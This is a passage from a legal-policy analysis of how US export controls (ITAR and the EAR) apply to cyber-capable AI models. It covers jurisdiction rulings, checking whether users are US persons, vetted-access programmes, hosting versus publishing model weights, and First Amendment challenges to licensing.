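The main benefit of a favourable ruling is that the company no longer has to rely on its own reading of vague entries. DDTC's determinations are binding, though the department can reconsider them. A product placed under the EAR stays there unless a change to the list or a later ruling supersedes the decision. A favourable ruling is not an export licence, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction* makes clear, and the company must still follow Commerce's rules.

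Another company's ruling is a poor substitute for obtaining one's own. DDTC generally publishes the product's name, manufacturer, description, outcome and date, but Glynn warns that these entries often contain too little detail to be useful. A ruling also does not bind anyone else unless they export exactly the same product. If DDTC cleared one developer's defensive model, a rival with a different model could treat the result as encouraging but could not rely on it.

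The drawback is that the developer must give several government departments a detailed account of the model's most sensitive abilities. DDTC does not generally release trade secrets, and an applicant can ask it to withhold information from the published entry. The disclosure may reveal little new if the developer already shows its models to the government before release, but it would put the information before officials who decide what belongs on the Munitions List.

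An unfavourable ruling is the larger risk. It could lead DDTC to examine past exports, and it would end any argument that the company was honestly unsure. If Products A and B share weights, the company should decide before filing whether to separate them.

Not requesting a determination does not avoid these problems, because the product's status is the same either way. DDTC can raise the matter itself, and members of the public can send it confidential tips about suspected violations. In 2026 several commenters wanted to use the commodity jurisdiction form to report companies, but the State Department told them to send tips instead.

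On balance, a request makes sense for Product B if the company expects to sell it abroad for long enough to benefit from the answer. It should file before those sales begin. For Product A, the disruption and the risk of an unfavorable ruling probably outweigh the benefit unless DDTC has raised a concern or the company plans a major change, such as releasing the weights.

### Advisory opinions

A company can also make a less formal request under section 120.22 of ITAR, asking DDTC for an advisory opinion on what a rule means or whether the department would be likely to approve a particular export. The opinion does not authorise an export or commit the department to granting a licence, and it cannot replace a commodity jurisdiction determination on whether a product is on the Munitions List.

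An advisory opinion is more useful when the product's status is not the main question. The company might accept that Product C is a defense article and want to know whether DDTC would let an allied ministry use it. Or it might ask whether an employee abroad who sends prompts to a controlled model on a US server receives technical data. In a commodity jurisdiction determination, DDTC would decide whether ITAR covers the model, but not whether using it this way is an export.

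## Restricting access to US persons or vetted customers

Limiting a model's users to US persons reduces how often exports occur but does not change the model's classification. This can still be valuable for Product B, the version for vetted defenders, while its status is in doubt, because the company will have few past exports to answer for if DDTC later rules against it.

The rule depends on both the recipient's status and location. Under eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, a person in the United States can send technical data to a US person who is also in the United States without exporting it. If a US citizen logs in from Berlin, the data leaves the country, so the company would need a licence or an exemption. Two Americans in Germany may share technical data with each other there if no foreign person receives it, but the company would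 still need a licence or an exemption to send it to them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) counts Puerto Rico and other US territories as part of the United States, so a location filter that admits only the fifty states would unnecessarily exclude US persons in those territories.

### Proving that a user is a US person

Living in the United States on an H-1B, L-1 or TN work visa does not make someone a US person, as the law firm Pillsbury points out. Embassies and international organisations are also foreign persons, and giving a defense article to an embassy in Washington is an export under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, even if it never leaves the city. But a Chinese-born engineer who has become an American citizen is a US person, and ITAR's rule about past citizenships does not affect her because it applies only to releases to foreign persons.

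Ordinary account data therefore proves very little about whether a user is a US person. A Brazilian doctoral student in Boston may have an American address, bank card and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and still be a foreign person. Someone in São Paulo can also appear to be in Boston by routing traffic through a server there. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that users can falsify their location and hide their identity, and have every incentive to do so.

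Checking a photo ID is better, but it usually establishes who someone is without showing whether they are a US person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driver's licences and national identity cards from most countries as accepted documents. Even an American driver's licence does not establish US-person status, since states issue them to people on work visas.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality when the Commerce Department's order arrived in June 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company then updated its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship and nationality data. Nationality alone is not enough to identify US persons under ITAR, because a Brazilian citizen with a green card is a US person.

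A real check would have several parts:

- The user shows a document that proves status, such as a US passport, a naturalisation certificate, a green card or proof of asylum.
- The company matches the document to a live image of the user.
- The company ties the account to that person, so that a colleague cannot borrow the password.
- The company checks the user's location at each session, since a verified user may travel.
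- The company repeats the status check from time to time, because a permanent resident can lose or give up that status.

OpenAI already requires individuals to pass an identity check and use a physical security key to access its cyber programme. The login credential on the key cannot be copied to another device, which makes casual sharing harder, but the owner can still give the key to someone else.

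### Companies and automated software

Corporate customers need checks on both the company and its individual users, because a bank that is a US person may have an analyst on a visa in its security team and system administrators in Frankfurt. The bank would have to name each user, confirm each one's status and keep everyone else out.

Companies can easily overlook administrators when they restrict access. Under the ITAR definition of a release, which CustomsMobile reprints, a company needs authorisation to give a foreign person a password or key that could open unencrypted technical data. The company would therefore need authorisation before giving the Frankfurt administrator such credentials, even if he never used them.

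A developer could ask the bank to certify that all its users are US persons. The certificate would be good evidence that the developer had taken care, and the developer might be able to sue if it were false. But if the analyst on a visa received technical data, the developer would still have exported it.

Software that calls the model automatically is the hardest case because there may be no user to verify. Suppose the bank's systems send new code to Product B every night and post the results on a dashboard that engineers in Bangalore read each morning. The access key identifies only the bank's account. The developer would have to approve each application separately, after asking where it runs, who controls it, where the results go and who can read them.

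Current controls on automated access cover part of this. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires customers at its basic level to replace access keys every seven days and will stop accepting these keys on December 15, 2026. It recommends credentials that identify a particular piece of software. OpenAI requires customers of its GPT-6 Cyber model to send requests from approved IP addresses. Both measures make stolen credentials harder to use, but neither would detect someone in Bangalore reading the dashboard.

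### What small errors add up to

Suppose a model is a defense article, the company offers it to any US person who signs up, and a million people apply. The figures below are hypothetical and illustrate the arithmetic. They are also based on the assumption that each foreign user receives technical data, which depends on how the company hosts the model and what the model answers.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
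|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10% of the million are foreign persons | 900,000 US persons, 100,000 foreign persons |
| Wrong refusals | The check rejects 1% of US persons | 9,000 US persons shut out |
| Wrong approvals | The check passes 1% of foreign persons | 1,000 foreign users |
| Shared accounts | 0.1% of the 891,000 correctly approved users each let in one foreign person | 891 more foreign users |
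| Releases, low case | Each foreign user receives technical data once | 1,891 possible violations |
| Releases, high case | Each receives it weekly for a year | 98,332 possible violations |

At the current maximum of $1,271,078 per violation, the theoretical civil penalty is about $2.4 billion even in the low case. The company would be very unlikely to pay that much. Keysight's settlement was less than a quarter of its maximum, and it is unclear how the State Department would count violations by a service that answers questions continuously. But the number of violations would far exceed the 24 in Keysight's case.

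Better document checks would solve only part of the problem. If the company cut wrong approvals from 1% to 0.1%, the number of foreign applicants admitted by mistake would fall from 1,000 to 100, but the 891 foreign users on shared accounts would remain. Beyond a certain point, the company should focus on how people use their accounts after approval.

A small product would admit far fewer foreign users by mistake. If Product B had 1,000 applicants from 40 companies, the same rates would produce about two foreign users. The developer could investigate both, find out what they had received and disclose the mistakes to DDTC.

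Verification systems can fail in practice. OpenAI found a technical fault in its checks for individual cyber users, removed access from the affected accounts and asked those users to verify again. Under ITAR, closing an account would prevent further exports but not undo earlier ones. According to Just Security, civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could still be liable even if a user had deceived the system.

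### The developer's own researchers

A company that blocks foreign customers can still make deemed exports to foreign researchers in its own laboratory. Just Security points out that internal models may be more capable than public ones and may lack their safeguards. An internal model could therefore give a foreign researcher controlled information that the public version would refuse to provide.

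Just Security describes foreign nationals as a substantial portion of the US AI workforce in key technical fields, but gives no figure. A company should count its own employees who are not US persons, rather than all those born abroad. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 technical employees were born abroad, and 180 of them are now citizens or permanent residents. ITAR's restrictions on releases would apply to the other 120, who are on work visas.

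Organizations usually manage these restrictions through a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may access controlled information and how the rules are enforced. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use such plans. Just Security recommends that AI developers include personnel screening, digital and physical security, training, regular audits and logs of internal model use in theirs.

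For Product C, the intelligence agency's version, the plan might work as follows:

1. The company lists everything it treats as controlled, including the weights, fine-tuning data, tools, evaluation results and design documents.
2. It names the people who need access and confirms that each is a US person or has the necessary authorisation.
3. It keeps the listed material in a separate repository and computing environment, with administrators who meet the same test.
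4. It logs prompts, answers and file transfers, and has someone review them.
5. It removes access when a person changes teams, and audits the list.

The separate environment is the most important safeguard because it can keep foreign persons from receiving controlled data, while a log can only show an export after it has happened. ITAR also treats an oral exchange of technical data with a foreign person as a release, so a Product C engineer could export a training method by explaining it to a foreign colleague over lunch, even if no one opens the repository.

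An internal AI agent should have only the permissions of the person giving it instructions. If a researcher on a visa can ask an agent to search the company's code, and the agent can read Product C's repository, the researcher effectively has access to that repository.

The Code of Federal Regulations treats a long-term contractor as a "regular employee" only if the contractor meets strict conditions, including working full time and exclusively for the company at its facilities. A licence or exemption that covers regular employees may then cover the contractor, but a foreign contractor who qualifies is still not a US person.

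Just Security argues that these plans can greatly reduce the risk without excluding international talent. That is plausible for Product C, which a small team can build in a separate area, but it would be much less plausible if the government treated the base model as a defense article. All 120 visa holders in the example might then lose access to the company's main research until the company obtained licences, which it might never get for Chinese nationals.

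### The limit that hiring law sets

Federal law generally forbids a company from hiring only US citizens, though doing so might seem simpler. Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (2020), prohibits employers from discriminating in hiring, recruitment or dismissal because of national origin. It also prohibits discrimination because of citizenship status against "protected individuals", who include citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents.

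ITAR uses the same section to define which protected individuals count as US persons, so the two laws conflict less than many employers assume. A refugee can work on Product C without an export licence, so ITAR does not justify rejecting her for lacking an American passport.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that ITAR and the EAR contain no hiring requirements. An employer may limit a job by citizenship if a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it. If the agency's contract for Product C requires citizens, the company can rely on that clause for that work but should not extend the restriction to its other jobs.

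The same guidance explains how to check status without discriminating. The employer should do an export assessment only for positions that involve controlled items, and should tell workers why it is asking. It should also keep the assessment separate from Form I-9, which every employer uses to record that a new hire may work in the United States. Workers may choose which acceptable documents to show for that form, and those documents often do not reveal their citizenship. An employer that demands a green card for both purposes takes that choice away.

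According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource*, General Motors combined the two checks from at least July 2019 until May 2021, and so demanded unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens. It also required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, although ITAR treated them as US persons. The company agreed to pay $365,000, separate the checks, train its staff and accept monitoring.

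The U.S. Department of Justice's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes a March 2026 case in which a Miami manufacturer and distributor agreed to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person. The department is also pursuing employers who favour visa holders over American workers. In February 2026 it announced its eighth such settlement since 2025, with a company whose AI-generated advertisement sought only people on certain visas.

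The law is less clear for applicants on work visas. They are generally not protected individuals, so the ban on citizenship-status discrimination does not cover them, but they are still protected against national-origin discrimination. Suppose a company would seek a licence for a British researcher but not for an equally qualified Chinese one, because US policy is to deny approvals for China. The company has a real export-control reason, but its rule closely tracks national origin. The Justice Department's guidance does not settle this case, so a company should get employment-law advice before adopting such a rule generally.

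### How the vetted-customer schemes work

AI companies have so far relied more on vetting customers than on requiring them to be US persons. The two largest developers of cyber-capable models both run vetting schemes that admit foreign participants.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. It named launch partners including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations where a breach of their software would cause great harm, and required each new member to meet its security requirements before getting access. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model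 Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how many are foreign companies or foreign governments.

Anthropic now also offers Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels since October:

- *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals may apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
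- *Red Team Access* covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems or, with further approval, a client's. Only organisations may apply, with up to 75 users each. A testing firm must show evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.
- *Specialized Access* covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

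OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two levels. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations and includes models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. That training matters for classification because a specialised model has its own weights and development history for DDTC to examine, whereas Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its public counterpart.

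| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Organisations; individuals at the lowest level | Organisations; individuals for Blue |
| Main checks | Security requirements | Identity or business registration, security controls, and proof of expertise for Red Team Access | Identity or organisation review, intended use, and a hardware key for individuals |
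| Foreign participation | Members in more than 15 countries | Accepts identity documents from most countries | Partnerships with several foreign countries; unavailable in some regions |
| Published US-person test | None | None | None |

The foreign partnerships are with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Those arrangements would need careful review if the product were under ITAR. Anthropic's published requirements for Red Team Access also allow government teams and do not specify that the government must be American. If Product B were a defense article, helping a foreign ministry's hackers use it could be a defense service as well as an export.

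A vetted customer may also have customers of its own, whom the developer has not vetted. Axios reports that OpenAI lets some security vendors build a trusted-access version of GPT-5.5 into their own products. OpenAI may know nothing about the users of those products, even if it knows the vendor well. Anthropic is stricter for now. A security firm may apply to use Anthropic's model on a client's behalf, but the client cannot give the model instructions and receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. This makes it easier to know who is using the model, though a report sent to a foreign client could still contain technical data.

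### Why vetting does not replace a licence

A developer vets customers to find out whether they are likely to misuse the model, whereas ITAR requires State Department approval for exports to foreign persons. A French hospital with an excellent security team would pass the developer's check, but giving it access would still require a licence. An American in the United States who intends to misuse the model but has no criminal record might pass the check and need no licence, because sharing technical data with a US person there is not an export.

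Vetting reduces the harm from mistakes. A developer that checks who owns its customers and how they plan to use the model is less likely to supply a foreign military by accident. If it later applies for a licence, it will already have much of the information officials want about the recipient and intended use.

Government involvement in vetting does not necessarily count as permission to give a customer access. Suppose officials help Anthropic review a Dutch power company for Specialized Access and raise no objection. If the model were a defense article, their review would not count as a licence from DDTC, which alone administers ITAR approvals. Anthropic should get written authorisation that covers the recipient, the item and the activity.

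Vetting its customers did not exempt Anthropic from the June 2026 controls. It had already limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, but it could restore access only after the government allowed it to serve a set of US organisations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). An ITAR licence requirement would override private vetting in the same way.

A cautious developer could combine both kinds of check while it waits for a ruling on Product B. For example, it could admit the American subsidiary of a Dutch bank, limit access to named US persons working in the United States, and require them not to share any technical data with colleagues in Amsterdam. The Dutch parent would have to wait for the ruling, even if it had the better security team.

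## Hosting the model or publishing its weights

Once a company has decided who may use its model, it has to decide where to keep the weights. It can keep them on US servers and offer hosted access, which lets customers use the model over a network without copying it. It can also place them on servers abroad or publish them for anyone to download.

If the model is a defense article, hosting it and publishing its weights lead to different exports. The provisions in the table come from *22 CFR Part 120*, which contains ITAR's definitions.

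| Form of release | What leaves the United States | ITAR provisions that might apply | Developer's best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from US servers | The model's answers | § 120.50(a)(5), if running the model for a foreign person is a defense service; § 120.56, if an answer reveals technical data | The user never receives the weights |
| Weights on servers abroad | The weights | § 120.50(a)(1), on sending defense articles out of the country; § 120.50(a)(6), on decrypting technical data | § 120.54(a)(5), the encryption exclusion, if the company only stores the weights there |
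| Weights published for download | The weights, to any country | § 120.50(a)(1) for downloads abroad; § 120.50(a)(2) for foreign persons in the United States | § 120.34, the public domain definition |

### Whether hosted access exports the model

Suppose a Dutch bank has an account for Product B, the version for vetted defenders, which runs on a server in Virginia. An analyst in Amsterdam uploads some source code and receives a list of its flaws. The code and the answer cross the Atlantic, but the weights stay in Virginia. The answer might contain controlled information. Lawyers disagree about whether this use also counts as exporting the model to the bank.

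The Commerce Department's older guidance suggests that a developer that hosts its model has not exported it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised a company that providing computing power over a network is a service outside the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. But that provider could not see which programs its customers ran on their data, whereas an AI company supplies the program itself.

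The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is a closer match. It concerned customers who used software on the provider's servers without downloading it. BIS reasoned that a foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. It reached the same conclusion for foreign government users of restricted encryption software. It warned that technology might still be exported, which for an AI model would most naturally mean technology contained in its answers.

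Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* criticised this reasoning as too literal, because a foreign customer who runs Photoshop on an American server can use it just as if it were installed at home, apart from a slight delay. This is a good policy argument, since a foreign spy agency might care only about getting a working exploit. But a customer without a copy of the model cannot remove its safeguards or keep using it after the company closes the account.

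In June 2026, Commerce contradicted its older opinions when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat hosted access as a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user who prompts Fable 5 sees an answer but not the weights or the architecture.

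Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13 Export*, excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy works well for the Dutch analyst but less well for a laboratory that is actually distilling the model. That weakness would justify action against suspicious bulk use, but not against every foreign user.

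The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a fast suspension is the cautious response if foreigners might unlock cyber abilities. This argument explains why officials wanted to act quickly, but it does not show that a person who receives an answer has received the model.

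Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software over a network. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend Commerce's controls to remote access. The vote suggests that legislators saw a gap in existing law, but a vote by one chamber does not settle what that law means. War on the Rocks describes the question as unsettled, which seems right, although the older opinions and the text of the EAR both favour the developer.

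### What ITAR's wording changes

BIS's opinions do not bind DDTC, which is not known to have published an equivalent opinion on hosted software. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that BIS's early cloud opinions covered few scenarios and made users, rather than providers, responsible for compliance. An AI developer cannot rely on that division, because it supplies both the model and the answers.

Some of ITAR's wording helps the developer. The basic definition of an export requires sending or taking a defense article out of the country, and the weights never leave. A release through inspection must reveal technical data, and an analyst who reads a list of bugs in the bank's own software learns nothing about how to build Product B. When the State Department adopted its definition of "release" in 2016, it agreed with BIS that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

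The largest difference from the EAR is that ITAR controls services. BIS views cloud computing as a service, which puts it outside most of the EAR, though under the 2009 opinion a provider still needs a licence if it knows it is directly helping with certain missile or weapons programmes. Under ITAR, hosted access could be controlled precisely because it is a service, since helping a foreign person operate or use a defense article is an export even if all the work happens in the United States.

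If Product B were a defense article, the company would be operating it for the bank whenever the analyst sent a prompt. The company could argue that letting someone use a machine is different from helping them use it, which is reasonable for an ordinary tool left with a customer but weaker here because the company provides the servers, runs the software and keeps it working. A developer should not assume that BIS's conclusion carries over to ITAR.

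The rule on giving foreign persons passwords to unencrypted technical data creates a smaller risk. If the weights are technical data, the government could argue that the bank's login gives its analyst access to them. A narrower reading of the rule is better, since it concerns information that unlocks encrypted data, and an ordinary login only lets the analyst ask the model questions. This reasoning does not extend to a password that lets an administrator copy the weights.

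ITAR also lacks the EAR's exception for object code. Its definition of technical data (eCFR) covers directly related software whether or not people can read it, so a developer that gave a colleague on a work visa a copy of controlled weights could not defend itself by arguing that weights are like object code.

Hosting in the United States is still the easiest of the three forms of release to defend, because the company keeps the weights and can cut off a customer. But if Product B's status is in doubt, the company should ask DDTC about hosted access before relying on it.

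### Storing weights abroad

A company may want to keep weights abroad as a backup, to give faster answers, or to process data in Europe for European customers who want this. Copying controlled weights to a server in Frankfurt is an export even if the company owns the server. Moving them from there to Singapore would be a reexport, and giving them to a new user within Germany would be a retransfer. All three normally need approval.

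The State Department created an exclusion for encrypted technical data in a rule published in the Federal Register (2019). Its purpose was to let companies send and store unclassified data through foreign communications infrastructure without exporting it. The exclusion, now in section 120.54, applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The data is unclassified.
- The data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, or between secure boundaries in their own countries.
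- The encryption meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with the related government guidance, or is at least comparable in strength to AES with a 128-bit key.
- No third party receives the means of decryption.
- The intended recipient is the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with authorisation to receive the data.
- Nobody sends the data from a country barred under section 126.1, such as China, or intentionally stores it in one or sends it to a person there.

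Data that only passes through a barred country on the internet does not count as stored there. The table shows how the exclusion applies to some common arrangements, assuming the weights are unclassified technical data unless otherwise noted.

| Arrangement | Does the exclusion apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An encrypted backup in Dublin, with the keys held by US persons in Virginia | Yes | The weights stay encrypted until someone returns them to Virginia |
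| The same backup, with keys managed by the Irish cloud company | No | A third party has the means of decryption |
| An encrypted backup in Shanghai | No | China is a barred country |
| An encrypted backup of a Product C trained on secret reports, if the weights are classified | No | The exclusion covers only unclassified data |
| An American engineer takes an encrypted laptop to Berlin and brings it back unopened | Yes | The engineer is both sender and recipient |
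| The engineer decrypts the weights in Berlin | No | The weights are unencrypted outside the United States |
| A Frankfurt server decrypts the weights to answer customers | No | The same |

The exclusion can therefore protect a backup but not a model in use, because a server normally has to decrypt weights before it can calculate with them. Under section 120.56(a)(4), using a key to decrypt technical data outside the United States is a release, and section 120.50(a)(6) makes that release an export, even if no foreign person sees the weights. An American engineer in Virginia who starts the Frankfurt server remotely would cause the export.

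Some chips offer "confidential computing", which encrypts a program's memory and decrypts the data only inside the processor. This can hide weights from the data centre's staff and might strengthen a licence application. But the processor in Frankfurt still works on unencrypted weights, and section 120.54 has no exception for that.

Even a well-run backup may fall outside the exclusion, which mentions only "technical data". If Product C is a listed system and its weights are software directly related to it, the weights count as technical data. If the weights are themselves the software that an entry lists, they may be a defense article in their own right. ITAR's definition of software supports this distinction, because it applies the licensing rules for technical data to software exports unless the list specifically enumerates the software.

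The EAR's parallel exclusion doesn't have this problem because it covers both "technology" and "software". The State Department may not have intended a narrower rule for listed software, but a company with Product C's weights has little reason to test whether the narrower reading is correct, since it can keep its backups in the United States.

### Whether published weights are in the public domain

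Publishing the weights is the least reversible choice. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A company that hosts its model can close the Dutch bank's account, but has no way to recall published weights from everyone who has downloaded them.

Publishing the weights is legally attractive because ITAR excludes information in the public domain from technical data. Section 120.34 defines this as published information that is generally accessible to the public through certain routes, including bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. Public release in any form also counts if the relevant government department has approved it. The route for fundamental research is limited to accredited American institutions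 of higher learning, so it does not cover an AI company's own laboratory.

The list does not expressly include posting on the internet. The State Department proposed adding it in 2015, and Export Law Blog observed that nearly every public library already had internet terminals. The department did not adopt that part of the proposal in its 2019 rule. This leaves some doubt about whether posting a model online counts as publishing it, although a developer could argue that a free download resembles an unrestricted subscription, and it would be strange to treat a freely available website as unpublished in 2026.

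A strict reader could also conclude that the exclusion doesn't cover published software at all. It refers to "information in the public domain", and the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* contrasts this with the EAR, which names software as well as technology.

The developer can reasonably argue that software can be in the public domain. The definition of technical data begins with "Information, other than software", and that exception would be unnecessary if "information" never included software. The public-domain exclusion also applies to the whole definition, which includes directly related software. In 2015, the State Department proposed moving software from the definition of technical data to the definition of a defense article and called this "not a substantive change". Its proposed public-domain rule referred to "technical data or software",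 so the department evidently thought that software could be in the public domain.

That answer works only for software that is technical data. If an entry on the Munitions List names the software itself, taking it out of "technical data" may not take it off the list. The State Department relied on this distinction in 1994, when the engineer Philip Karn asked about Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. The department treated the printed book, including its source code, as public domain, but ruled that a disk containing the same code was a defense article. A federal court upheld the decision in 1996. The government moved control of most encryption to the Commerce Department before an appeals court could rule on the merits.

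Weights are more like the disk than the book, because people download them to run them. If Category XI(b) covers Product C's weights as intelligence software, they will probably stay on the list after publication. If DDTC treats them as directly related software, the public-domain argument is stronger, but the developer would still have to address how the weights became public.

### Publishing an item that ITAR already controls

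Publishing controlled weights does not excuse a violation caused by publishing them. Suppose Product C is controlled and the company posts its weights online. The weights are not in the public domain at that moment, so sending them to the first person who downloads them in Amsterdam is an unlicensed export. If posting the weights also made that export lawful, any company could avoid ITAR by releasing controlled material to everyone.

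The State Department has long maintained that a person needs authorisation before publicly releasing controlled technical data. In 2015 it proposed adding this requirement to the definition of public domain. Export Law Blog objected that the department had described the definition very differently in the 1990s, when it was defending its encryption controls in court. The definition's wording gives the critics some support, because it lists several routes into the public domain and requires government approval for only one, public release in any form. A person who publishes through a bookstore or library could argue that they don't need approval.

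A developer that believes its weights are controlled would still be reckless to rely on that argument. A later recipient, such as a student who finds Product C's weights on hundreds of websites, can argue that they are now generally accessible, but the company that first posted them would still be responsible for doing so.

A developer that wants to publish Product A's weights should therefore settle the product's classification first. If the classification turned out to be wrong, every later download could add to the harm, whereas a developer that only hosted the model could limit the damage by closing foreign accounts.

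### Published software under the EAR

Publication has a much clearer effect if a model is outside ITAR. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and expressly includes posting on public websites. Publishing Product A's weights would therefore generally free them from Commerce's licensing requirements, whether Commerce regarded them as technology or software.

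The company must let people share the weights. If it approves each person who downloads them and forbids passing on copies, it has not published them in this sense. Harvard Law Review suggests that the rule gave Anthropic a plausible defence in June because Fable 5 was widely available. That defence looks weak because Anthropic kept the weights private and sold the public only the model's answers.

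The government has mostly not restricted open weights. The Biden-era control on model weights did not cover published ones, and *The Open Weight Paradox* says this is because enforcement becomes impractical after publication. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). However, Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to a sanctioned country may require a licence.

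Commerce's rule also has exceptions. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR, as do files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a firearm. The firearm exception is the more important precedent for AI, because it covers files that are dangerous when someone runs them through a machine. Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of cyber-capable models.

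### Three lawsuits over publishing code

A licence requirement for publication may also violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require the government's permission before someone speaks. The most relevant cases concern encryption programs and files for making guns.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence under ITAR, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

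In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. By then Commerce controlled encryption exports. The majority relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also objected that officials had too much discretion, without firm time limits or adequate court review. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and Commerce relaxed its rules before they did. The opinion's reasoning is still influential but not binding.

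In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged limits on posting encryption programs online for his course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government can still regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The rules had changed, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they passed that test.

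In 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. DDTC told the company to treat the files as controlled while the company sought rulings on them, and the company took them down. It sued in 2015. The next year, the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the State Department's rules during the lawsuit. It reasoned that the government could never fully undo a mistaken release, while the company's loss would be temporary if it won. The court did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

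In 2018 the State Department settled and agreed to let the company publish. Several states sued, and a federal court in Seattle blocked the change on administrative-law grounds. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to Commerce's control, where the exception for ready-to-use gun files applies.

These cases give good support to the idea that source code can be speech, but much less to a company that wants to publish a dangerous program before a court has ruled. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning about irreversible harm would apply especially strongly to weights that could help people hack hospitals or power companies.

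### Whether weights are speech

Vagle (2026) finds it unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

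The best argument for protecting weights as speech starts from *Junger*. A file can be useful to a machine and still communicate something to people. Researchers study weights to learn how models represent ideas, and they also modify weights and publish their own versions. A rule against publishing weights would interfere with that exchange, even for scientists who never use a model for hacking. ITAR's procedures also have some of the faults that troubled the Ninth Circuit, because DDTC has no firm deadline for a final ruling and the law limits judicial review.

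Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. If so, developers could claim that suppressing a model also suppresses what it would have written. This argument is more useful against restrictions on a chatbot's answers than against a control on weights, because a government worried about cyberattacks could object to what the weights let people do without objecting to any opinion the model might express.

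The government's best argument is that weights differ from the source code in *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote individually and almost nobody can read directly. Most people download them to run the model. On this view, a control on cyber-capable weights regulates a tool, and any burden on researchers is incidental. The government can also argue that a mistaken release is permanent.

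The government's argument about readability is strong, but it does not justify every kind of control. A short review before release, based on the model's tested hacking ability and open to challenge in court, would be easier to defend than an indefinite ban on publishing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but says their developers should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. A court looking for a less restrictive alternative to an export ban might favor such a duty.

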